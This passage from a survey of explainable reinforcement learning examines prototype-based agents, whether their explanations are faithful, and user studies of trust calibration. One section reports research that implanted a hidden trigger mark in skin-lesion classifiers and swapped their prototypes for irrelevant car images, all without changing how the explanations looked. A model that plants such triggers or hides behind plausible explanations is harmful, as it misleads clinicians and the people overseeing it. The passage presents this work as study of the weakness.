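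All these experiments used image classifiers, but the objection applies at least as strongly to PW-Net, which keeps the original agent's encoder unchanged, along with any shortcut in it. For example, a PW-Net could be wrapped around a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle. A sensible prototype for "move up" would show the ball high on the screen and the agent's paddle below it. Since the opponent follows the ball, the opponent's paddle would be high too. A user would read the explanation as "the agent moves up because the ball is above it, as in this example", and nothing in the picture would contradict that. PW-Net gives a separate score for each prototype, which makes it easy to test for the fault by moving the opponent's paddle, but a user who sees only the picture would have no reason to try this.

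The difficulty remains even when the features have names. The solar plant's charging prototype is a state with cheap electricity, strong sun and a low battery. If the encoder had learned to ignore the price, a state that differed only in having expensive electricity would score just as highly. The agent would charge, and the explanation would be an example in which charging made sense largely because electricity was cheap.

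Another risk is that two states may score as similar but have nothing in common except the action, because the projections are trained only to reproduce the original agent's actions. In an extreme case, a projection could reduce each state to a single number, the original agent's score for turning left. If this is 2.0 in the current state and 2.1 in the stored left bend, the squared distance is 0.01 and the similarity is 4.61, which is very high. But the current state might be a straight road on which the car has drifted too far to the right. The explanation "this is like the left bend" would then mean only that the original agent would turn left in both states, which restates the action without giving a reason for it.

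Only experiments can establish whether real PW-Nets come close to this extreme. A good choice of prototypes reduces this problem somewhat, because a prototype always has the highest possible similarity to itself. If people chose a right bend as the example for turning left, the network would tend to turn left at that bend, and training would penalise those mistakes. This protects against a badly wrong example, but the network could still match a sensible one for the wrong reason.

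### Learning prototypes while learning to act

*This State Looks Like That*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents ProtoSAC, an agent that learns its prototypes during its own trial-and-error training rather than by copying an earlier black-box agent.

ProtoSAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that trains two components together. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the returns they will lead to. The actor gradually shifts towards actions with high estimated returns, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. SAC is mostly used where actions are amounts. For each state, a standard actor computes a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and draws the action from it. The mean is the typical action, and the width determines how much the actions vary randomly.

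In standard SAC, a neural network computes the mean and width of a new Gaussian for every state. ProtoSAC's actor has a set of prototypes, each representing a cluster of states and with its own Gaussian. In each state, the actor combines these Gaussians into a *mixture*, giving more weight to prototypes that are more similar to the state.

For example, a car is approaching a barrier in the middle of a wide road. The agent has two prototypes with narrow curves, one with a mean steering value of −0.6, a firm left turn, and the other with a mean of 0.6, a firm right turn. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that draws from the mixture will steer left about nine times in ten and right otherwise. If the weights are equal, it is equally likely to pass the barrier on either side, but an agent that averaged the two means would steer at 0 and hit the barrier. Users therefore need to know how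 the agent combines its prototypes, because the same prototypes and weights can produce a safe policy or an unsafe one.

The advantage of this design over a standard actor is that people can go through the prototypes one at a time and see the typical action for each. Because SAC favours varied actions, a wider curve also suggests that the exact action matters less to the return in that kind of situation.

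ProtoSAC learned to act through prototypes from the beginning and performed as well as standard SAC on eight control tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to landing a spacecraft. Earlier attempts to make agents readable by copying a trained network mostly dealt with short lists of possible actions, so good results with continuous actions are a useful advance. But matching SAC's performance does not show whether people understand the prototypes.

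*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning From A Mixture Of Interpretable Experts* describes an earlier design with a similar structure. Each "expert" proposes an action according to the state's distance from a prototypical state. The prototypical states come from the agent's recorded experience so that people can recognise them. A complex network still estimates returns, as the critic does in ProtoSAC.

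The critic isn't used to choose actions after training, so it doesn't make those choices harder to follow. But it does limit what the prototypes can explain. They can show that the car steers at about −0.6 when it meets a barrier of this kind, but not why training produced −0.6 rather than −0.3, which depends on the critic's estimates during training. PW-Net has the same limit, because its projections copy an agent, and why that agent steers that way remains unknown.

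### How far ProtoSAC avoids the objection

ProtoSAC avoids the part of the objection about copying. A PW-Net takes its encoder from an agent that never used prototypes, and its projections must then fit that agent's actions to examples chosen by people, who may divide up situations quite differently from the agent. ProtoSAC learned to act using its own prototypes, so it has no such mismatch and no second agent whose behaviour the prototypes might misrepresent.

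If the agent compares raw measurements, people can check how similar a state is to a prototype. In the pendulum task, for instance, a state might have an angle of 0.1 and a speed of 0.2, while a prototype is upright and still, with 0 for both. The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from the angle and 0.04 from the speed. An engineer can see that speed accounts for most of the difference and can argue that angle should count for more. If the agent first passes the state through an encoder, the distance can't be broken down this way, and a prototype may be close to the current state for reasons nobody can see. The summary published with the paper describes the agent's reasoning as "directly inspectable". The step from similarities to actions is inspectable in both cases, but the similarities themselves are inspectable only if the agent compares quantities that people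 understand.

An agent that uses a camera or a game screen cannot realistically compare raw measurements. In Pong, the ball covers so few pixels that a screen with the ball at the top has almost the same pixels as one with the ball at the bottom, yet the two require opposite moves. Such an agent needs an encoder to extract the relevant features. The eight control tasks are therefore a favourable setting for prototypes, and good results on them would not show that the likenesses remain understandable when the input is an image.

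Training the encoder and the prototypes together doesn't solve the problem either. ProtoPNet was trained this way, and experiments with altered pixels and JPEG compression still showed that its measure of similarity differed from people's. Training an encoder only to earn reward does even less to align it with human judgements of similarity, because any similarity that leads to good actions is enough to earn reward.

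Training them together does let designers reward the encoder for agreeing with human judgements of likeness, which PW-Net's frozen encoder does not allow. *ProtoX* (2022), which explains a trained agent through prototypes, includes a similar step. It trains an encoder to recognise visual similarity, because users may reject an explanation that treats two very different-looking states as alike. But visual similarity is not always the right standard for choosing actions. Two Pong screens can show the ball in the same place while it is moving up in one and down in the other, and a good player would treat them differently. Two roads can look nothing alike and still both require braking. An encoder that followed visual similarity too closely would produce examples that convince users but give the agent a poor basis for its actions.

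## Where prototypes come from, and whether the likeness is real

People choose the example states for a PW-Net. This is easy for a driving agent that sees pictures of the road, because anyone can recognise a left bend. It is much harder in Humanoid Standup, where a simulated body has to stand up. As Vamshi and Yang point out, the state is a long list of numbers and the agent sets 17 values at every step, so few people could pick out a typical moment for any one value. Researchers have therefore developed programs that find the examples.

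As with ProtoPNet, such a search often produces a list of numbers that doesn't match any state the agent has encountered, so the program has to link it to a real state.

### Four ways to find examples automatically

Borzillo and colleagues designed Shared-PW-Net to learn its prototypes during training. It keeps the original agent's encoder but uses a single projection for all the prototypes, so their distances are on the same scale, which a PW-Net does not guarantee. Each action has a few slots, and training decides which prototype from a common pool fills each one. At first a slot holds a blend of several prototypes, which narrows to one over 30 passes through the training data. Two actions may share a prototype, but a penalty discourages one action from using the same prototype twice. After the first ten passes, the program on every second pass replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded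 state. Training then continues so the rest of the network can adjust.

For the game Car Racing, one version with six prototypes used one for steering left and two for steering right. The left-steering prototype also filled a slot for accelerating, and the right-steering ones filled slots for braking. Borzillo and colleagues interpret the accelerating examples as roads without pronounced bends, so the same picture has to illustrate both a left turn and a road straight enough to speed up on. People came up with these descriptions by looking at the pictures after training had assigned the prototypes to actions.

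Vamshi and Yang choose the prototypes before they train the wrapper. They record the original agent's encoded states, each a list of about 100 numbers, and assume that these lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a *manifold*. A small piece of the surface is nearly flat, so their program fits flat three-dimensional patches to groups of neighbouring states. It then trains a small network to keep states on the same patch close together. The network also gives each action an anchor point and draws that action's states towards it. The recorded state nearest each anchor becomes that action's prototype, and Vamshi and Yang then train an ordinary PW-Net with these prototypes fixed.

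This method needs a fixed list of actions. When actions are amounts, the program labels each state by the action with the largest amount, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Left and right have separate labels in Car Racing. But a walking robot's motor would get the same label for pushing forwards and backwards, and the single example for that label can show only one of the two.

*ProtoX* needs no access to the agent's network. It learns from 30,000 recorded state-action pairs and trains its own encoder. Every 25 passes, it replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded state, and at the end it merges duplicates. In one level of Super Mario Bros., merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17. The explanation is post hoc because the original agent still plays the game.

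A single state can leave out what led up to it, so *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) uses stretches of history as prototypes. Its agent keeps the voltage within limits in a model of a Slovenian electricity network, where seven customers have solar panels and batteries. Each prototype covers one day, in 96 steps of 15 minutes. The program sorts recorded stretches into three clusters and uses those nearest the centre of each as prototypes. The clusters correspond to periods of low demand, ordinary daytime operation, and sunny periods when solar power pushes the voltage up. At each step, the wrapper compares the last 96 steps with the prototypes and combines the similarity scores into an action.

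This wrapper earned 95 per cent of the original agent's reward, while a PW-Net with single-state prototypes earned 99 per cent. Experts at the network company said that the explanations matched their own understanding, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that their method does not select rare but critical states, because cluster centres represent common behaviour. During an unusual fault, when operators would most want an explanation, the wrapper could therefore only compare the situation with ordinary ones.

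### Two very different scores for PW-Net*

Borzillo and colleagues compared Shared-PW-Net with two simpler wrappers that also learn their prototypes and weights but have no slots. PW-Net* replaces its prototypes with real states only once, at the end of training. PW-Net** replaces them on the same schedule as Shared-PW-Net. The table combines their average rewards with those Vamshi and Yang reported in 2026.

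| | Car Racing, 2023 | Car Racing, 2026 | Pong, 2023 | Pong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original black-box agent | 218.41 | 219.56 | 11.94 | 12.07 |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 220.72 | 10.72 | 10.72 |
| PW-Net* | 112.05 | −10.23 | 8.85 | 8.64 |
| PW-Net** | 111.97 | – | 9.97 | – |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | – | 13.03 | – |
| Vamshi and Yang's method | – | 220.91 | – | 14.96 |

The two Car Racing scores for PW-Net* differ widely, although both studies started from the same publicly available driving agent. The scores probably come from different versions of PW-Net*. Vamshi and Yang attribute theirs to Kenny and colleagues and describe two extra training objectives, one that groups states around prototypes and another that keeps the groups apart. Borzillo and colleagues mention neither objective and describe a single projection and a replacement at the end. Vamshi and Yang also do not say whether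 they ran PW-Net* on Car Racing themselves or took the score from the earlier paper.

In Pong, the two scores for PW-Net* are almost the same, possibly because the agent chooses from a fixed list of moves, while in Car Racing it must set how much to steer and how hard to press the pedals. If a state is at a squared distance of 0.01 from a learned prototype, its similarity score is 4.61. If the final replacement increases the squared distance to 1, the score falls to 0.69. In Car Racing, that prototype's contribution to the steering or the pedals would shrink by 85 per cent. In Pong, the agent's move would change only if another move now had the highest total.

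The action errors in the 2023 study are consistent with this explanation. The average squared difference between the wrapper's actions and the original agent's was 343.80 for PW-Net*, with its single late replacement, and 2.88 for PW-Net**. Small differences in set-up could plausibly move such an unstable wrapper from 112 to −10. In LunarLander, Vamshi and Yang report that PW-Net* averaged 131, plus or minus 90. Someone would have to run both versions on the same agent to settle the matter.

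Vamshi and Yang use the weak results of PW-Net* to argue for finding prototypes before training the wrapper. But their comparison omits Shared-PW-Net, which learns its prototypes and weights together and matches the original agent. They also describe the comparison as controlled, with the same training settings and random seeds, yet they took PW-Net's scores for Pong and Car Racing from the 2023 paper by Kenny and colleagues. This makes their advantage over PW-Net in Pong, 14.96 against 10.72, less certain.

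### What equal reward hides

A good reward does not show that the examples are good. For Humanoid Standup, Vamshi and Yang had no hand-picked examples, so they gave PW-Net the average encoded state for each action. Its mean reward was 74,980, while their own method earned 75,113 and the original agent 74,931. Each mean reward is uncertain by about 800, so searching for examples made no measurable difference to the reward.

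The choice of prototypes can still matter. When Vamshi and Yang used the centres of clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering method, the reward was −1.56 in Car Racing and −19.47 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. They do not explain why cluster centres failed in these games when simple averages, which k-means produces when there is only one cluster, succeeded in Humanoid Standup.

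Agents that earn equal rewards can also behave very differently. PW-Net* and PW-Net** both earned about 112 in Car Racing, even though one's action error was more than 100 times the other's. Steering in this game runs from −1 to 1 and each pedal from 0 to 1, so PW-Net*'s average squared error of 343.80 suggests that it output values far outside those ranges. The game presumably replaced them with the nearest permitted values.

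In Pong, Shared-PW-Net earned more reward than PW-Net but chose the same action as the original agent slightly less often, in 88.1 per cent of states against 88.9 per cent. PW-Net** also earned more reward than PW-Net* but agreed with the agent less often, in 81.7 per cent of states against 84.8 per cent. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because the game has six actions but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still.

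Shared-PW-Net's prototypes, like PW-Net's, therefore explain the wrapper and only partly explain the agent it copied. About one explanation in eight would be for an action the original agent did not take.

This matters more for ProtoX, whose only purpose is to explain another agent. It chose the agent's action in 93 to 96 per cent of states across four game settings. High agreement is easier to achieve when an agent often repeats its last action. If an agent held every action for ten frames, a copy that always repeated the agent's previous action would be right 90 per cent of the time and wrong at every change. The designers of ProtoX therefore tested it separately on the states where the agent's action changed:

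| | Pong | Seaquest | Mario, level 1-1 | Mario, level 8-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoX, all states | 95% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| ProtoX, where the action changes | 84% | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| Network without prototypes, where the action changes | 80% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

ProtoX does much more than repeat the last action. When the agent changes action, the prototypes reduce ProtoX's agreement with it by 3 to 12 points in Seaquest and Mario, but not in Pong. People most often want these changes explained, and in Pong ProtoX got about one in six of them wrong.

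### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

Even when a wrapper chooses the right action, its prototype pictures may be misleading. The earlier experiments on ProtoPNet, in which a bird's head matched a stomach and traces of JPEG compression affected the scores, showed that a network can score images as similar when a person would not. Baniecki and Biecek went further by giving a bird classifier prototype pictures of cars, which are irrelevant to its task.

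The classifier, ProtoViT, also compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored bird parts with parts of car photographs and trained the network further. Accuracy at identifying birds fell from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent in the best of three networks, from 86.1 to 83.6 in the second, and from 84.5 to 77.8 in the smallest. One network identified a seabird called the least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to depend on colour, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations are guesses.

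One of the networks had 2,000 prototypes, and its last layer could use the similarity scores as measurements from fixed points, whatever the pictures showed. In much the same way, you can find your position on a flat map from your distances to three landmarks that are not in a line, whether they are churches or petrol stations.

The researchers manipulated the networks deliberately, and this worked best on networks that had already learned to classify birds with bird prototypes. When they used cars as the examples during the original training, accuracy was only 69 to 77 per cent. A network trained normally is therefore unlikely to end up with such absurd examples.

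In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek altered networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. A small mark in the corner of an image changed the result in 82 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the network. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than 5 points. The prototypes could stay nearly the same, so a user could not tell from them that the mark had changed the diagnosis. Such an attack requires access to the training process, but medical images also contain accidental features that networks can learn as shortcuts without any attacker.

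### What carries over to agents

Prototype agents that use an encoder share the weakness behind these results, even when each prototype is tied to a real state. Shared-PW-Net, ProtoX, and Vamshi and Yang's method all find the nearest recorded state, but the network's own measure of distance determines which state is nearest.

Other features of these agents should make absurd examples easier to notice. A driving wrapper has perhaps six prototypes instead of 2,000, and each shows a whole scene instead of a small patch, so a user can look through them all in a minute and would certainly notice a bird among them. A PW-Net's weights are also fixed by hand, so its last layer can't adapt to irrelevant examples as ProtoViT's did. But its projections can adapt, and they may be flexible enough to produce the same result.

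Baniecki and Biecek attacked only image classifiers. Borzillo and colleagues, Vamshi and Yang, and Dobravec and Žabkar did not test their agents with irrelevant prototypes or hidden marks. An agent could be more fragile than a classifier, because one wrong action can lead it into unfamiliar states.

A simple version of the car experiment would be to give a Car Racing wrapper frames from a different game as its prototypes, retrain it and measure the reward. If it still scored about 219, the same score with pictures of bends would not be evidence that the likeness to those bends mattered. If the reward fell sharply, the wrapper would at least need relevant examples to drive well.

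### Separating two kinds of likeness

In Super Mario Bros., the player has to jump over both a hole and a green pipe, which look nothing alike. *ProtoX* therefore trains for *visual similarity* and *scenario similarity* in separate stages.

In the visual stage, the encoder learns from sets of four states. The first two come from about the same time and have the same action, and the encoder learns to place them close together. The third is also from about that time but has a different action, and the fourth is from a distant part of the game. The encoder learns to keep these two apart from the first pair and from each other. The designers then freeze the encoder and add a layer that can rearrange the states slightly, with a penalty for changing the distances between them. Before this layer, the states closest to a jump over a hole were other jumps over holes, but after it they included jumps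 over the pipe.

A strong penalty preserves visual similarity but may keep holes and pipes apart, while a weak one allows the layer to group states by action alone. The visual stage also only approximates human judgement, because the encoder was trained without human labels of which pictures look alike, on the assumption that frames close together in time usually do.

To show what a prototype stands for, the designers overlay the 60 states most similar to it. For one prototype in Seaquest, a submarine game, the submarine's position varied but there were always enemies to its right. The overlay is more informative than a single picture, but it doesn't explain everything. The agent sometimes fired before an enemy came into view, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting at nothing.

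The designers also tried to diagnose a faulty Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment of collision to a clear stretch at the start of the level. When the designers covered parts of that picture and measured the change in similarity, only the sky seemed to matter. They concluded that the agent looks only at the sky.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. ProtoX uses its own encoder and never examines the agent's network, so the test shows only what ProtoX relied on. If an agent never jumps, ProtoX can copy it without detecting enemies, but the agent itself might detect the enemy and run into it anyway. To find out, the designers would have to remove the enemy from the game and check whether the agent's behaviour or its network's output changed.

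### Other defences

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks are harder to manipulate than prototypes, because people label the concepts during training and can compare them with the image. They did not test this by attacking a concept bottleneck. They also describe how other researchers made prototype-based text classifiers more robust by adding deliberately altered examples to the training data, and a method that lets people correct a network's prototypes.

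Some checks are weaker than they appear. Dobravec and Žabkar measure how close each prototype is to its 25 nearest stretches of history, to check that it represents common behaviour. But they measure closeness in the network's own encoding, so a prototype could pass even if the encoder grouped those stretches for a reason that made no sense to an operator.

Changing the game gives a more independent check. To test a left-bend prototype, researchers could reverse the bend and leave everything else alone, which should sharply reduce the similarity score. They could then restore the bend and change the colour of the grass, which should hardly affect the score. If the score changed with the grass instead, they would know that it did not measure the likeness users saw in the picture. This test is easier with a simulated agent than with a classifier of bird photographs, because a simulator can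 redraw the road.

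## Whether explanations produce justified trust

Even a faithful explanation can lead people to rely on an agent at the wrong times. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, for example by letting a car drive without intervening. *Trustworthiness* is how reliably the agent does its task in the conditions it encounters. People have *calibrated trust* if they rely on the agent where it is reliable and not elsewhere. An explanation can raise or lower trust without changing how reliable the agent is.

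Each time an agent acts, the person supervising it either relies on it or steps in:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person relies** | Task goes well | Mistake gets through |
| **Person steps in** | Needless interruption | Mistake averted |

Suppose a self-driving car makes the right decision in 90 of 100 situations. Its driver relies on it in 80 of the 100 but cannot tell good decisions from bad ones, so on average the driver accepts 8 of the 10 mistakes. The next table compares this driver with two others, one who receives an explanation that is merely reassuring and one who receives an explanation that makes most mistakes visible.

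| | Relies, car right | Relies, car wrong | Steps in, car right | Steps in, car wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Reassuring explanation | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Revealing explanation | 78 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The reassuring explanation halves the needless interruptions but lets one more mistake through. If each mistake counts as 50 needless interruptions, the total rises from 418 to 459. With the revealing explanation, the total falls from 418 to 112, although the driver relies on the car exactly as often as with no explanation. A researcher who only asked the drivers how much they trusted the car would probably prefer the reassuring explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a good explanation teaches people when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions.

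### When an explanation should lower trust

In one case from road tests of the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), the driver was right to become more cautious. CW-Net sits inside a car's planner, the network that chooses the car's path, and makes the last part of the planner base its decisions on named concepts such as "close to cyclist". Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional trained it on 130 million labelled scenes, then installed it in a robotaxi with an experimental planner that had known gaps.

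A self-driving car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. According to MIT News, the explanations showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision and that an emergency braking procedure had stopped the car. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that the driver became more careful around the cyclist after noticing that the planner was ignoring the cyclist.

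The driver's trust was misplaced because it was based on a planner that had failed. Counting the car's mistakes would not have revealed this, because the car as a whole did the right thing every time. Emergency braking starts only when the car is already too close, so the driver had good reason to slow down earlier.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Because the concept was named, anyone in the car could check it by looking at the road. This check would not expose a concept that is correct for the wrong reason, like the "ball height" that an encoder computes from the opponent's paddle.

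The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do, but does not say by how much. Better predictions should help people decide when to take over, although a passenger who foresees a mistake may still react too late. Both accounts come from institutions that developed the method.

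### Foreseeing failures with prototypes

In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that the earlier PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than either standard explanations or black-box agents. The case for prototypes needs the comparison with standard explanations, because outperforming black-box agents would show only that prototypes are better than no explanation. Kenny and colleagues designed both the network and the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

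Vamshi and Yang tested the prototypes that their program selects for Car Racing. They showed two groups of 25 people the same 20 driving scenes. The agent drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten from an altered version with new types of road and red obstacles. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations" to finish the track as fast as possible and that no explanation was available. Everyone rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

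In the ordinary scenes, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the altered scenes, the group with prototypes rated the car's safety more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate it. This is what we would expect from better-calibrated trust, since the prototypes lowered trust only where the agent failed. In their discussion, Vamshi and Yang give the direction of the difference but not its size.

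The design does not show why the prototypes helped. The agent was safe in every ordinary scene and failed in every altered one, so a participant could get all 20 right by distrusting anything unusual. The prototypes showed ordinary roads, which may have made the red obstacles look more out of place. If so, any 4 or 5 pictures from the ordinary game might have worked as well. The text given to the other group may also have increased the difference between the groups, because "millions of simulations" sounds reassuring.

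Two changes would help settle this. A third group could see randomly chosen pictures of ordinary driving instead of prototypes, and the altered scenes could include some in which the car drives safely. If people shown prototypes predicted failure in those scenes too, they would have learned to be wary of unfamiliar roads without learning how this agent responds to them. That wariness is useful to a driver, but people can learn it without a prototype network.

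Participants in the same study also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated the program's prototype for accelerating about the same as the one people had chosen, and slightly preferred the human choices for the other actions. These ratings measure how plausible the prototypes seemed to participants, not how faithfully they reflect the agent's decision-making.

In his survey of the literature up to 2024, Saulières counted 238 works that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 of them, or 23 per cent, compared their explanations with those of another method. He separately counted 55 that tested their method in a user study. For most methods, then, a developer could not tell from the original paper whether an older or simpler explanation would have served users better.

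### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), one of the more informative comparisons in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), showed the same people four kinds of explanation. It used four agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for as long as it survived, so it learned to die.

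The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and had to choose the agent's goal from the four possibilities. Everyone answered four questions for each of these kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training
- a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
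- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

The same 20 screens appeared with explanations of all four agents, so people could not work out the answer from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The "confident" columns in the table combine answers marked confident or very confident.

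| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but with the sentences they did little better than guessing. The reward forecasts produced the second-highest accuracy, but people rated them lowest for understanding, so anyone choosing among the explanations by those ratings would have ranked them last.

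People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the videos, and even then only 60 per cent of "very confident" answers were right. For the next-action sentences, the figure was 21 per cent. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies of agents with different rewards that also found low accuracy with high confidence.

The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between goals. People shown the reward forecasts recognised the agent that was trying to die in 50.5 per cent of cases but averaged only about 30 per cent for the other three. The dying agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the numbers. If the designers had given it a positive reward for dying, this clue would have disappeared.

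Accuracy with the next-action sentences peaked similarly, at 46.5 per cent, for the agent trying to survive. Part of this came from a preference for the answer "survive". People chose it in 144 of their 400 answers, so even without any information, answering at that rate would have made them right about 36 per cent of the time when survival was the true goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

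Such a preference would be a serious problem in practice, because the agents that most need investigation often pursue unexpected goals. Even with the videos, people identified the agent trying to die only 45 per cent of the time. They mistook it for a ghost hunter in 28 per cent of cases and for an agent trying to survive in 21 per cent.

The saliency maps consistently misled people, and the most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that a person can infer a goal from a saliency map only if the network relies on the same features that the person considers important for that goal. If the map highlights the same objects for an agent whose goal is to die as for one whose goal is to eat dots, a person will choose the more ordinary goal.

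With only four questions per explanation, the study gave little information about each participant. Some participants were confused by the task, and the survey had no checks that people were still paying attention. The agents also made moves that did not suit their goals. These problems probably reduced accuracy for all four explanations, but they do not easily account for the videos' large advantage.

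### Why the videos helped, and what that means for prototypes

A single move can fit several goals. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left, she may be heading for dots, fleeing a ghost or running into one. The next-action sentence and the saliency map cover only that move, while the video continues until the difference is visible. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with the simulated rescue workers. It could not distinguish searching from rescuing when both policies chose the same next step.

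However, information about the future was not enough by itself. The reward forecasts covered 40 steps, but people had to work out what kind of play would produce those rewards. The four explanations also differed in format, so the study cannot separate the effect of showing the future from that of using video. The task also suited the videos, because a goal becomes apparent over many moves. A test of which object affects the next move might favour saliency maps, although the experiments of Atrey and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

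The success of the videos gives prototypes less support than it first appears to. Both explain an agent with examples, but a prototype is usually a single state with an action attached. For Ms. Pac-Man, it might be a still picture of the maze labelled "move left", which would not show the dots she ate next or the ghost she met. Such a prototype is much closer to the next-action sentence than to the video.

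The videos also depended less on similarity between situations than a prototype network's explanations do. Those explanations are wrong if the similarity visible in the picture is not the one the network measures. But a clip of an agent chasing ghosts lets viewers guess that it tends to chase ghosts, even if the clip begins in a situation unlike the present one. Towers and colleagues did not compare their videos with randomly chosen clips of the same agent, so people may have benefited simply from watching it play.

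More direct evidence comes from image recognition. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw explanations from ProtoPNet, the network that recognises birds by their parts, answered 51.5 per cent of questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. People who saw several examples of each prototype scored 62.1 per cent, probably because several pictures of wings that share only a colour show that the colour matters, not the shape or position.

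Both results suggest ways to improve prototypes for agents. Since each prototype is a recorded state, a program could show what the agent did over the next few seconds. It could also show several states that the network scores as similar, as the overlays of 60 states in *ProtoX* do. People would then be more likely to notice when the examples have nothing relevant in common. Another user study would have to test whether this improves their decisions about when to rely on the agent.

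### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers rely too heavily on asking people whether an explanation is clear or satisfying. The answers are opinions, which can depend on who takes part and how the researchers word the questions. Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring whether people can use the explanation to do something. The table lists their main suggestions and a drawback they mention for each.

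| What researchers measure | Drawback |
|---|---|
| How well people predict the agent's next actions | Says little about long-term plans |
| How well people identify the agent's goal | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| How well people predict its next sub-goal | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Whether people know what change in the state would change the action | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to find |
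| How well people and agents complete a task together | They may succeed without the explanation |
| How often people and agents get in each other's way | Difficult to measure |

They also suggest timing people's answers, though times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long for three of the four explanations. With the fourth, the next-action sentences, correct answers took longer, perhaps because people had to imagine how the move could serve each goal.

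These measures improve on ratings, but none of them measures calibrated trust directly. To do that, researchers would have to let people choose whether to rely on the agent, then record each choice and whether the agent was right, filling in the four cells of the table at the start of this section. A joint task comes closest, because people who rely on the agent at the wrong times will usually get a worse result.

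Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in several states. After four trials, the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they would fully rely on its decisions. These ratings alone don't show whether the trust was justified, because a person can follow every branch correctly and still not know whether the resulting move is good. A rating of 5 is a good result only if the tree deserves full reliance.

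Even a simple count of correct predictions can mislead. Suppose an agent expects returns of 5.1 from moving left, 4.9 from moving right and −3 from standing still, so it moves left. Someone who predicted "right" has understood the situation better than someone who predicted "stand still", but both predictions count as wrong. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can give misleading results. In a study with 69 participants, they used a measure called Loss in Value to find out which people their explanations served well, and when.

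A score based on lost value would count the first mistake as 0.2 and the second as 8.1. This suits a supervisor who wants to foresee serious errors. It is less suitable for testing whether someone understands the agent's behaviour because, like VIPER's weights, it ignores choices that make no difference to the return.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they make possible

Developers need explanations for a different purpose, which is to find out what is wrong with an agent and fix it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure this directly. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, researchers deliberately break an agent and give a language model that can write and run code the job of repairing it. The language model may use one explanation method as often as it likes within a fixed budget. The score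 is

repair score = (return after repair − return of broken agent) / (return of healthy agent − return of broken agent)

with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. Suppose the healthy agent earns 9 points and the broken one earns 1. If the language model raises the return to 7 with an explanation, the repair score is 6/8, or 0.75. If it reaches 5 without one, the score is 0.5, so the explanation gets credit for the difference of 0.25. The researchers also plan a comparison in which the language model receives a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

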